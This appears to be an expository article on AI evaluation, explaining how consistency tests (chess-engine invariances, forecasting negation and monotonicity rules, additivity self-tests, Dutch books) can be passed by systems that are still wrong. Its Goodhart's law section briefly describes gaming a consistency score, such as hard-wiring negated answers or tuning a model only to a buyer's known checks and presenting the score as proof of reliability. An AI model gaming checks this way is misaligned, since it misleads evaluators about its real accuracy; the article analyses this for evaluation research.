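# Consistency tests and correctness: how a model can satisfy every checked rule and still be wrong

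## What a consistency test checks

A consistency test checks for errors in an AI system's answers when nobody knows the right answers. The tester asks the system two or more related questions and checks whether the answers fit together. If a forecasting model puts a 70% chance on a bill passing and a 60% chance on the same bill failing, the tester knows before the vote that at least one number is wrong. Researchers have run such tests on chess engines, on language models that forecast events or decide legal cases, and on ordinary software. A system can pass these tests and still be wrong, because false answers can be consistent with each other.

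Most evaluation of AI works by marking. An evaluator collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them and counts the matches. The right answer to a question is usually called the *ground truth*, and it exists whether or not the evaluator knows it. *Correctness* is agreement with the ground truth. Marking requires knowing the ground truth, and often the evaluator can't. Nobody has solved chess, and as Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, even top players can't act as testers who know the expected result, because they are much weaker than the engines. A forecast about 2035 has no outcome yet. A judge who jails a suspect never finds out whether that suspect would have reoffended if released.

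The evaluator can still observe what the system does. A chess engine, a language model and a written bail policy are all *decision rules*, mappings from situations to outputs or actions, and anyone with access can test a decision rule on as many situations as they like. They can't observe correctness, so they measure a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for it. Zhang (2026) observes in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* that a family of evaluation methods for unlabelled data relies on consistency as that proxy, usually implicitly.

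### From related questions to a proof of error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out the general scheme. Let f be the model, x1, x2, … the inputs, and y1, y2, … their unknown ground truths. A *consistency rule* pairs a relation P among inputs, which a person can verify, with a relation Q that must then hold among the ground truths:

P(x1, x2, …) ⟹ Q(y1, y2, …)

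The tester can't see the y's, but can see the model's outputs, and so checks those instead:

P(x1, x2, …) ⟹ Q(f(x1), f(x2), …)

Suppose P holds for the inputs and Q fails for the outputs. The ground truths satisfy Q, so at least one output differs from its ground truth and is wrong. We can conclude this without knowing the value of any y. A *consistency test* checks a system's outputs against one or more such rules.

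Fluri and colleagues illustrate a consistency test with football. A team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of the title has to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group. If the model gives only 40% for the group, then the title forecast is too high, the group forecast is too low, or both are wrong, and the test can't show which.

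The simplest rules require *invariance*, which means that outputs should match, exactly or within a tolerance, when the inputs mean the same thing, such as two wordings of one question. *Negation* rules require the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to one. Fluri and colleagues measure the size of a violation as |p(A) − (1 − p(not A))|, which for the bill above is |0.7 − 0.4| = 0.3. *Monotonicity* rules fix an ordering. The men's 100-metre world record can only fall or stay the same, so a model's forecasts of it for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 must not rise. The size of a violation is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and their correct order. This measure runs from 0 for a perfect ordering to 1 for a fully reversed one. A system is *coherent* if it satisfies a full set of axioms, such as those of probability, which is a much stronger requirement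 than satisfying any one of these rules.

The ground truth for a forecast could be the outcome, 1 or 0, or the probability that the available evidence supports. The negation rule holds under both definitions. Under the first, however, every forecast short of certainty is already slightly wrong, so the second definition is the one that makes a violation informative.

A violation also proves an error only if the rule itself holds. A tester may treat two paraphrases as equivalent when they describe slightly different events, and then a mismatch between the model's answers doesn't prove that either is wrong. Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that always hold, accepting that they will miss some errors so that every violation they find is real.

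### What a pass leaves open

A system that is right about everything passes every valid consistency test, because the correct answers themselves obey the rules. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether language models give the same factual answers in different languages, distinguishes the two properties by noting that perfect accuracy implies perfect consistency. But a perfectly consistent system can still be wrong. Suppose a chess engine's evaluations obey the rotation rule on every board. If the sign of every evaluation is flipped, the engine rates won positions as lost and lost positions as won, but it still obeys the rule on every board, so rotation tests can't distinguish it from the original.

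Passing a consistency test falls short of showing correctness in two ways. First, a finite number of passes doesn't show that the system obeys the rule on all inputs. More testing narrows this gap, but for some rules a full proof is computationally infeasible (for invariance under small adversarial changes to the input, the problem is NP-hard). Second, a system can obey the rule on all inputs and still be wrong, like the sign-flipped engine, so even a full proof wouldn't rule out such errors. The errors that remain are *consistent errors*, wrong answers that a system repeats across samples, rewordings or related questions.

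A failure is quite different. One counterexample is enough to establish that some output is wrong, whatever the system's record elsewhere.

### The chess experiments

Fluri and colleagues chose chess because engines play it far better than humans do. People can see who wins a game but can't tell whether an individual evaluation is correct. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, it outputs the expected result for the player to move as a number between −1 and 1, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. By default, the search examined 400 nodes per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play.

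They tested four rules. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should stay the same (*forced moves*). Playing the engine's own preferred move should also leave the evaluation roughly unchanged, apart from a small legitimate drift as the game nears its end (*recommended moves*). Swapping the two sides' set-ups gives an equivalent position (*position mirroring*). On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change the game (*board transformations*).

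The researchers tested the first three rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so they tested the last rule on 200,000 randomly generated ones, applying seven symmetries to each and recording the largest gap in evaluation. The table shows how often evaluations that should have agreed differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | Gap > 0.05 | Gap > 0.25 | Gap > 0.5 | Gap > 0.75 |
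|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Large gaps were rarer than small ones. About 180 of the random boards had a gap above 0.5, which is half the distance from a draw to a win. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the first reports the largest gap across seven symmetries on artificial positions. In one case, a person could work out which output was wrong. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black was 0%, because the move let White force mate.

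More search reduced failures, but by a smaller factor than the increase in computation. On recommended moves, raising the budget eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the share of positions with gaps above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, a factor of three. The share with gaps above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%, a factor of about six and a half.

Random sampling was also poor at finding the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues replaced it with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random boards, keeps those with the largest gap in evaluation between the board and its 180° rotation, and recombines and alters them over 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, 0.01% of randomly sampled boards had a gap above 0.75, compared with 0.09% in the first run of the genetic algorithm and 0.2% and 0.08% in two more runs. Small gaps became less frequent, falling from 15.0% of boards to about 9%. A violation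 rate therefore depends on how the inputs were chosen as well as on the system, and a low rate may only mean that the search was not thorough.

A failed check implies little about the engine as a whole. Leela beats every human player and still failed all four rules. Stockfish, the other leading open-source engine, also failed all four, and a side experiment on it shows how loosely consistency and strength can be connected. As Fluri and colleagues put it, "it is very well possible to fail consistently". They compared a version with a neural-network evaluation against one with a handwritten evaluation. Both had 81,000 search nodes, a budget at which the neural version would win a large majority of games between them. On forced moves, the weaker, handwritten version had gaps above 0.05 in 25.0% of positions, against 11.1% for the neural version, and the difference was larger on board transformations.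 But on mirroring the rates were nearly equal, at 25.8% and 25.0%, and on recommended moves the handwritten version did slightly better, with 23.2% against 25.6%.

Martin and colleagues defend Stockfish more strongly. They replicated an earlier study that had applied rules of this kind to the engine (software engineers call the technique metamorphic testing) and had found frequent violations when Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead. The violations reappeared under the original conditions, but most went away with positions from real games and deeper searches, and for any given position there was a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. The main cause was the order in which the search considers legal moves, which changes when the board is flipped. Martin and colleagues conclude that the violations result from how modern engines search and are not a bug. That is a reasonable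 argument for leaving Stockfish unchanged, but the test still found an error at the shallow depth, because two equivalent positions had different scores and at least one of those scores must have been wrong.

Language models do far worse on such rules. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate positions written in standard chess notation. Five of the six ran without extended reasoning. On 500 pawnless positions and their 180° rotations, each model gave evaluations within 300 centipawns (three pawns' worth) of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs. Many answers rejected the rotated board as illegal, and 818 of them wrongly claimed that one side had more than one king. The models were apparently misreading the notation, which is more useful to know than the failure rate. On the other four transformations tested,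 ranking the models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two changed places.

### Bail decisions and sports records

Besides chess, which has exact rules, Fluri and colleagues tested bail decisions, where people disagree about the right answer. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail, then altered each record in ten ways, five better and five worse. People who disagree about bail can still agree that a longer criminal record shouldn't improve a suspect's chances. In 78 cases (5%), the decision moved the wrong way. Only ten of these were switches between yes and no, and the others involved an undecided answer.

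Fluri and colleagues don't read the low rate as a sign of good judgement, because each record had only a few features. A model can easily apply a simple rule to such records, and simple rules tend to be consistent whether or not they make legal sense.

Results were worse in forecasting. On 50 questions about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as sports records or the number of people who have climbed Everest, GPT-4 broke the ordering badly (a violation above 0.2) on 16% and GPT-3.5-turbo on 42%. Both models are old now, but GPT-4, the newer one, also did better on negation, with 10.9% bad violations against 52.6%. A consistency score may well be a fair guide to quality across models that nobody has tuned for the score.

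### Goodhart's law

Problems arise when people use the score to choose or train models. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had seen estimated relations between money, incomes and interest rates break down in several countries, almost always for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. For testing, *Goodhart's law* means that a proxy stops tracking its target once people select or train systems to score well on it.

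*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which selecting for a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. In the paper's notation, G is the goal and M is the proxy, and a regulator keeps only the options whose M is above some threshold. For a consistency test, the options are candidate models, G is accuracy, and M is a consistency score.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If M = G + noise, selecting for a high M favors lucky noise as well as real quality, so a lab that keeps the most consistent of a hundred model versions will usually find it less accurate than its score suggested. When G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a model two points above average on M is, on average, one point above average on G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to correct, since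 an evaluator who knows the noise distribution can discount for it. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normal noise only weakens the correlation between M and G, whereas noise with a sufficiently heavy tail makes it negative among the top scorers.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relation between consistency and accuracy no longer holds. Among ordinary models, the more consistent ones may also be more accurate, but the highest scores may belong to models that give nearly the same answer to everything. Discounting for noise doesn't help, because data on ordinary models don't show that the relation fails at the extreme.

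In *causal* Goodhart, the evaluator or developer changes the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a developer could have the system answer only the positive form of each question and return one minus that probability for the negated form. This would make the negation score perfect without improving the forecasts.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. For example, a vendor who learns which rules a buyer will check can tune a model to those rules alone and present the resulting score as evidence of reliability.

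Fluri and colleagues provide a little evidence on what such pressure does. They changed the prompt so that GPT-4 first stated the opposite question and then answered both together. Bad negation violations fell from 19 to 5 of 175 question pairs. Bad violations rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions on paraphrases, which the new prompt didn't target, and from 30 to 35 of 51 question sets on a test of Bayes' rule. These increases are too small to show that the prompt did harm, but there is no sign that the gain on negation carried over to the other rules. Someone who looked only at the negation score would have concluded that GPT-4 had become a far more consistent forecaster.

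## How far a passed test narrows the possibilities

A failed test proves an error, while a pass only narrows down what the system could be. A tester who knows nothing about a system's decision rule has to allow for every possible mapping from questions to answers. Each check excludes the mappings that break it, and the mappings that remain after all the checks, right or wrong, form the *solution set*. Obeying the rules on every input proves only that a system belongs to this set.

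If a model answers ten yes/no questions and the negation of each, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers. The negation rule requires opposite answers within each pair, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, only one of which is entirely correct. The test excludes 99.9% of the possible sets, but it doesn't restrict how the model answers the ten original questions, because any ten answers are consistent if the model reverses them for the negations.

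An easy way to find wrong members of a solution set is to alter the right answers without breaking the rules, as with the sign-flipped chess engine. If we swap every yes and no on the correct sheet, each pair still has one yes and one no, so the sheet passes with all twenty answers wrong. For probabilities, the equivalent is replacing each p with 1 − p. The yes/no swap is also an obstacle for researchers who try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activations.

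Adding a rule can exclude one alteration but still allow another. Suppose the right probabilities are 10% for Argentina winning the World Cup and 80% for Argentina surviving the group stage. The swap replaces each probability p with 1 − p, giving 90% and 20%, which breaks the ordering rule. Replacing each p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) instead pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1, giving 1.2% and 94.1%. These forecasts still obey the ordering and negation rules, and rewordings still get equal answers, but the forecaster is now badly overconfident.

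### The additivity test

In arithmetic, we can sometimes list the whole solution set. In 1993, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a method for testing numerical programs without a table of correct outputs. In *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, Goldreich (2016) credits their work with pioneering property testing, the study of how to use a few queries to tell whether a large object has a property or is far from having it.

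Their test applies to functions that are *additive*, meaning f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third. Magniez points out in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error* that this check takes only two additions, whereas computing the function itself takes a multiplication.

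Suppose a program should compute 3x modulo 17, the remainder when 3x is divided by 17, but a bug makes it compute 5x modulo 17. The test checks whether the outputs for x and y add up, modulo 17, to the output for x + y. For x = 4 and y = 6, the program returns 3 and 13, which add up to 16. It also returns 16 for x + y = 10, so it passes. The correct outputs are 12, 1 and 13. Because 5(x + y) = 5x + 5y, the program passes for all 289 pairs of inputs, but its output is correct only for x = 0 and wrong for the other 16 inputs.

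There are 17¹⁷ mappings from these inputs to these outputs, or about 8 × 10²⁰. Additivity cuts them down to 17, because the value at 1 fixes all the others: f(2) = f(1) + f(1), f(3) = f(2) + f(1), and so on. Every additive function here therefore has the form bx, with b between 0 and 16. It's hard to imagine a consistency test that narrows the possibilities much more, yet 16 of the 17 remaining functions are wrong on every input except 0. One of them is a *trivial solution*, which passes the test but carries no information. It has b = 0, so the program returns 0 for every input. Multiplying every output of the right function by 13 gives the buggy one, since 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves 5 modulo 17.

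A single known value exposes the bug. The tester works out by hand that f(1) = 3, runs the program on 1 and gets 5. A test item whose right answer the tester knows independently of the system under test is called an *anchor*. The input 0 is also an anchor, but it excludes none of the 17 additive functions, because f(0) = 0 for all of them.

The number of anchors a tester needs depends on how many other answers the rules determine from each one. Additivity connects every input to every other, so one anchor is enough. The negation rule connects each question only to its own negation, so the ten pairs above need ten anchors. Additive functions of several variables fall in between. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) extends the test to functions of m variables, and its tester needs m known values, one for each variable.

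### What the theorem guarantees

A real program has too many pairs of inputs to test them all, so the tester checks pairs chosen at random. Suppose the program differs from every additive function on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Goldreich proves that each random check then fails with probability at least δ/2 or 1/6, whichever is smaller. For δ = 0.1, each check has at least a 5% chance of failing, so the program would pass 60 independent checks less than 5% of the time, however large the domain.

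The proof defines a new function whose value at x is the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all y. If f is additive, these values are all equal. If f has scattered errors, most of them still agree, because most don't involve a faulty input. Goldreich shows that when fewer than one check in six fails, the new function is exactly additive and differs from f on a fraction of inputs no larger than twice the failure rate.

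Programmers can also use the vote to repair a faulty program. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states that if a program on strings of bits disagrees with some linear function on a small fraction ε of inputs, a single randomly chosen vote gives that function's value with an error probability of order ε. But the vote restores the additive function that the program is close to, which need not be the one the programmer wanted. On the buggy program, every y gives the same wrong value, 5(x + y) − 5y = 5x.

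So the test guarantees only closeness to *some* additive function, and only if the pass rate is high. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, lecture notes from MIT, gives an example due to Coppersmith. Let the inputs be numbers modulo a large multiple of 3, and let f(x) be 0, 1 or −1 according to whether x leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. A check fails only if x and y both leave a remainder of 1 or both leave a remainder of 2. That happens for two of the nine combinations, so f passes 7/9 of the consistency checks, or about 78%. Yet the nearest additive function always returns 0, and f disagrees with it on two thirds of inputs. *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing* (2025) reports that the known guarantee for all finite groups holds at pass rates above 7/9, the rate in Coppersmith's example, and that the test "fails catastrophically" when the pass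 rate is low.

Tolerances cause a similar problem, because small mismatches can accumulate. Testers often accept them, as Fluri and colleagues did with chess evaluations. Magniez describes a function, θx log₂(|x| + 1), that misses exact additivity by no more than 2θ times the larger input but drifts away from every straight line. If the correct function is 3x, adding this one with θ = 0.01 gives a program that passes every additivity check allowing a mismatch of 2% of the larger input. Its output is 0.3% too high at x = 1 and 6.6% too high at one million, and the relative error grows without limit.

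### The second check

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld wanted to know whether a program computes the intended function, so their full self-test includes a second check. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) calls it the neighbor test. It picks a random z and checks that the output changes by the right amount from z to z + 1. For 3x modulo 17, that amount is 3. The buggy program's output always changes by 5, so the program fails for every z.

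Checking only f(1) = 3 in place of the neighbor test would let some wrong programs pass. A program could return 3 at x = 1, perhaps because the programmer had corrected that one case, and 5x everywhere else. It would pass the check at 1, and on a large domain, random additivity checks would almost never hit the exception. The neighbor test uses the fact that f(1) = 3 at random points, so a program can't pass it with only a few correct values.

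The discrepancy, which is the right output minus the program's output, shows why both checks are needed. If the program is additive, so is its discrepancy. In the example, the discrepancy is 3x − 5x = −2x, which additivity checks can't exclude because it is additive but not zero. The neighbor test requires the discrepancy to be the same at z and z + 1, and an additive function that never changes from one input to the next is zero everywhere.

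The self-test for multiplying ordinary integers also has an anchor, even though it consists of the additivity check alone, because the tester must know the factor to run that check. Suppose a program should multiply by 3 and accepts inputs from 0 to 15. The inputs 9 and 12 add up to 21, which is too large, so the tester subtracts 16, runs the program on 5 and adds 3 × 16 = 48 to the output. A correct program gives 27 + 36 = 63 for the two separate inputs and 15 + 48 = 63 for their sum. A program that multiplies by 5 gives 45 + 60 = 105 and 25 + 48 = 73, so it fails.

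Devadas and Rubinfeld give two algorithms that differ mainly in where the factor b comes from. In the first, for programs that should multiply by a particular b, the tester supplies b. They calculate that 96 checks on pairs adding up to 2ⁿ and about 709 on random splits are enough to give at least a 3/4 chance of catching a program that is wrong on an eighth of its inputs. The second, for programs that only have to be linear, gets b by dividing the program's own output at 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ, then runs the same checks. A program that multiplies by 5 instead of 3 fails the first algorithm but passes the second, because the second takes its reference value from the program and so tests consistency rather than correctness.

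### A pass as evidence

Most evaluators can't list the solution set, and they may still reasonably feel more confident after a pass. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers to questions of some kind are right, that right answers always pass a check, and that wrong answers pass it 60% of the time. Then

P(right | pass) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.87.

The odds that the answer is right start at 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. This multiplier is the pass rate of right answers divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. In practice, right answers sometimes fail because the model gets the companion question wrong. If they passed 90% of the time, the multiplier would fall to 1.5. If training taught the model to pass as reliably with wrong answers as with right ones, the multiplier would be 1, and a pass would be no evidence that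 the answer is right.

Repeated checks can quickly raise the probability that an answer is right. If ten passes are independent, a wrong answer passes all ten checks with probability 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, and the probability of being right reaches 0.998. Independence here means that, among wrong answers, passing one check doesn't make passing the next more likely, which is a strong assumption. A model that has learned a wrong date for a battle will probably give that date under every rewording, and if it does, the other nine passes add no information beyond the first.

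The table shows three cases, and in each, 60% of wrong answers pass any single check. In the middle column, half the wrong answers are consistent errors that pass every check, and the other half pass each check independently 20% of the time. In the last column, the same 60% of wrong answers pass every check.

| Checks passed | Independent passes | Half of wrong answers always pass | Same 60% pass every check |
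|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.885 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.889 | 0.870 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.889 | 0.870 |

An evaluator can't tell which column applies from the pass rate on single checks alone. If a share c of wrong answers pass every check, no number of passes can raise the probability that an answer is correct above 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2c). To reach 0.99 with these numbers, c has to be about 4% or less. An evaluator can estimate c only on questions with known answers, by measuring what share of the wrong answers pass every check.

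Choosing the inputs at random doesn't make the passes independent in the required sense. The tester can independently draw ten thousand pairs for the program that computes 5x, but all ten thousand passes follow from the program being additive. They are excellent evidence against scattered errors, but not against a consistent error such as computing 5x. Comparing the program with a second one has the same problem if the two share a history. Warmbrand warns that a mistake in coding the first program is likely to recur in the second, in which case both give the same wrong output.

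### When passing settles the matter

Sometimes only one answer can pass the test. A sudoku solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 block contains each digit once. Many grids satisfy these rules, and exchanging all the 1s and 2s in one grid produces another. The printed clues are meant to rule out all but one. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (2012) explains that a valid puzzle has exactly one solution, and that a puzzle with too few clues has several. So if a finished grid obeys the rules and matches the clues of a valid puzzle, it is correct, and there is no need to compare it with the published answer.

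The clues work as anchors, and again there must be enough of them to leave only one solution. Seven are never enough, because at least two digits are missing from the clues, and swapping those two throughout any solution gives another. The 2012 paper's computer search through the possible solution grids found no valid puzzle with 16 clues, so the minimum is 17. But 17 clues aren't enough for every grid. In *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, Eppstein and Zhang (2026) construct one that needs 18.

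Checking that two n × n matrices A and B have the product C by redoing the schoolbook multiplication takes about n³ steps. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that takes only about n² steps. It multiplies B by a random vector r of 0s and 1s, multiplies the result by A, and compares that with Cr. The two always agree if C is right, and agree with probability at most 1/2 if C is wrong. Repeating the check with new random vectors gives nearly the same certainty as redoing the multiplication, and for large matrices it takes far fewer steps.

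To derive the bound, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. With the other entries of r held fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th component of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make that component zero. At least half of all vectors r therefore reveal the error. When C has a single wrong entry, exactly half do, because the check catches the error only when the j-th entry of r is 1.

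After k rounds with fresh random vectors, a wrong C survives with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which for k = 20 is less than one in a million. The bound of 1/2 applies to every wrong C in every round, so no error survives consistently, and the Bayesian calculation can treat the passes as independent. Ten passes raise the probability that C is right from the same 0.8 as before to above 0.9997. The tester must draw the vectors after C is fixed, because a supplier who knew them in advance could produce a wrong matrix that agreed on all of them.

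Passing every check implies correctness if and only if every member of the solution set is correct. Even when some members are wrong, passing settles the answer to a particular question if all members answer it correctly, as all additive functions do at x = 0. If the tester runs only a sample of the checks, every wrong candidate that matters must also have a reasonable chance of failing each sampled check.

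Test results can't show whether the condition holds, because that depends on the rules themselves. For sudoku, the puzzle's author has to establish that the solution is unique. For matrix products, uniqueness follows from the definition, since A and B have only one product. For a set of consistency rules, it is often easier to show that the condition fails. If an evaluator can find one change to the answers that still satisfies every rule but turns a right answer into a wrong one, then those rules can't establish correctness, however many questions the model answers. Swapping yes and no is such a change for the negation rule.

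Logic has a strict version of this gap between consistency and correctness. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel showed that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. It follows that adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" produces no contradiction, even though the enlarged theory proves the false statement that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms. For each particular number, the enlarged theory also proves that the number doesn't encode such a proof.

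## Coherent probabilities and the bad forecasters who have them

Consistency between probabilities can be defined exactly in terms of betting, with each stated probability treated as a price. The forecaster who put a 70% chance on a bill passing and a 60% chance on it failing should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it passes, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it fails. A bettor can sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor keeps 30 cents whether or not the bill passes. A set of bets like this one, which guarantees the forecaster a loss, is called a *Dutch book*.

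In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem showing that a finite set of stated probabilities avoids every Dutch book if and only if the numbers fit some probability distribution over the possible outcomes. One direction is easy to prove. If the forecasts come from a distribution, any set of bets priced at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so it can't make a profit in every outcome.

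Under the theorem, the answers need only fit *some* probability distribution, which may have nothing to do with how legislatures or stock markets behave. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem and similar ones about choices to evaluate language models without labelled data, but warns that the beliefs behind a coherent model's answers "could be terrible". He also points out that, because the theorem is an equivalence, a model whose answers avoid every Dutch book can't fail any further test of rationality on the same answers.

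### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measurement. They list the finest outcomes that a set of events can distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against. The bettor looks for the stakes with the best worst case:

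max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Total stakes are limited because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit. With this limit, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. For the bill, the bettor bets half a unit against each event and makes a profit of 0.15.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability for the combined range. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each range and sell a third of a unit on the combined range. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the bettor keeps a third of the gap, about 0.011.

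This profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single number. In the stock example, raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the union by 0.011 makes the three numbers coherent. The two quantities are always equal, and the proof starts by considering the bettor's worst probability distribution over outcomes instead of the worst single outcome. This doesn't change the profit, because an average can't be lower than its lowest component. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the profit is also the same if the distribution is chosen first and the bettor responds. The bettor's best response is to stake everything on the event where the distribution and the forecast differ most, so the worst distribution for the bettor is the one that makes this largest difference as small as possible, and that minimum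 is the distance. The argument also proves the harder half of de Finetti's theorem, because if the profit is zero then so is the distance, and some distribution fits the stated probabilities exactly.

The nearest coherent forecast may still be far from the right one. Andrews and Sarkar's experiments suggest that models can become coherent without learning anything about the events. They asked 15 models about next-day returns for 100 combinations of stock and date. Each combination had 14 related events, and the models answered every question in a separate session. The profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the person asking mentioned feeling optimistic about the stock or having a phone battery at 70%. When it received all 14 questions in one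 query, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. The single query contained no extra information about the stock, but it let the model make its answers consistent with each other.

A profit of zero applies only to the events in the set, and adding events can raise the profit but never lower it. Testing everything at once soon becomes impractical, since 30 unrelated yes/no questions have 2³⁰, or about a billion, joint outcomes. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete in general, while checking small groups of questions remains feasible.

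### Ten checks for forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) generate groups of two to four logically related questions from forecasting questions and put each one to the model separately. They again measure inconsistency by a bettor's guaranteed profit, but they limit that profit differently, by having the bettor trade with a market maker whose prices move with each trade. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

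For an event A and its negation, the bettor moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, with r chosen so that the profit is the same either way. This gives

V = −2 log(√(p(A)(1 − p(not A))) + √((1 − p(A)) p(not A)))

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and V is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues use this value as their threshold for every check, and a group fails if its V reaches it. The bill's forecasts, 0.7 and 0.6, give a V of 0.095. The formula penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than the simple difference that Fluri and colleagues used. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but V is 0.057 for the second, over five times as large as for the first. In the second pair, the forecaster has put the chance of not A at both 11% and 1%.

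The table lists the ten checks. The last column shows what happens if a forecaster answers 50% to every question.

| Check | Condition | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 1 = 1, passes |
| Paraphrase (A and B equivalent) | p(A) = p(B) | 0.5 = 0.5, passes |
| Consequence (A implies B) | p(A) ≤ p(B) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 1 = 1, passes |
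| And | max(p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5, passes |
| Or | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1, passes |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | 0.5 against 1, **fails** |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.25 against 0.5, **fails** |
| Chained conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 0.125 against 0.5, **fails** |
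| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | 0.5 = 0.5, passes |

The constant forecaster passes seven of the ten checks without reading the questions. It clearly fails the other three. On the conditional check, for example, V is 0.069, about seven times the threshold. Two of the failed checks involve multiplying probabilities, but so does the expected-evidence check, which the forecaster passes because a weighted average of 50% and 50% is 50%. The third failed check, the "but" check, involves only addition. The forecaster fails it because if two events can't both happen and each has a 50% probability, the probability that one of them happens must be 100%, not 50%.

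A forecaster can pass all ten checks without knowing anything about politics, sport or the economy, although Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a variety of checks is difficult "without a consistent world model". A small change to the constant forecaster, which they also mention, is enough. Suppose it treats every basic question as an independent toss of a fair coin. It still gives 50% to each, but it gives 25% to "A and B" and to "B and not A", 75% to "A or B", and 12.5% to "A and B and C". To give these answers, it only has to understand "and", "or" and "not".

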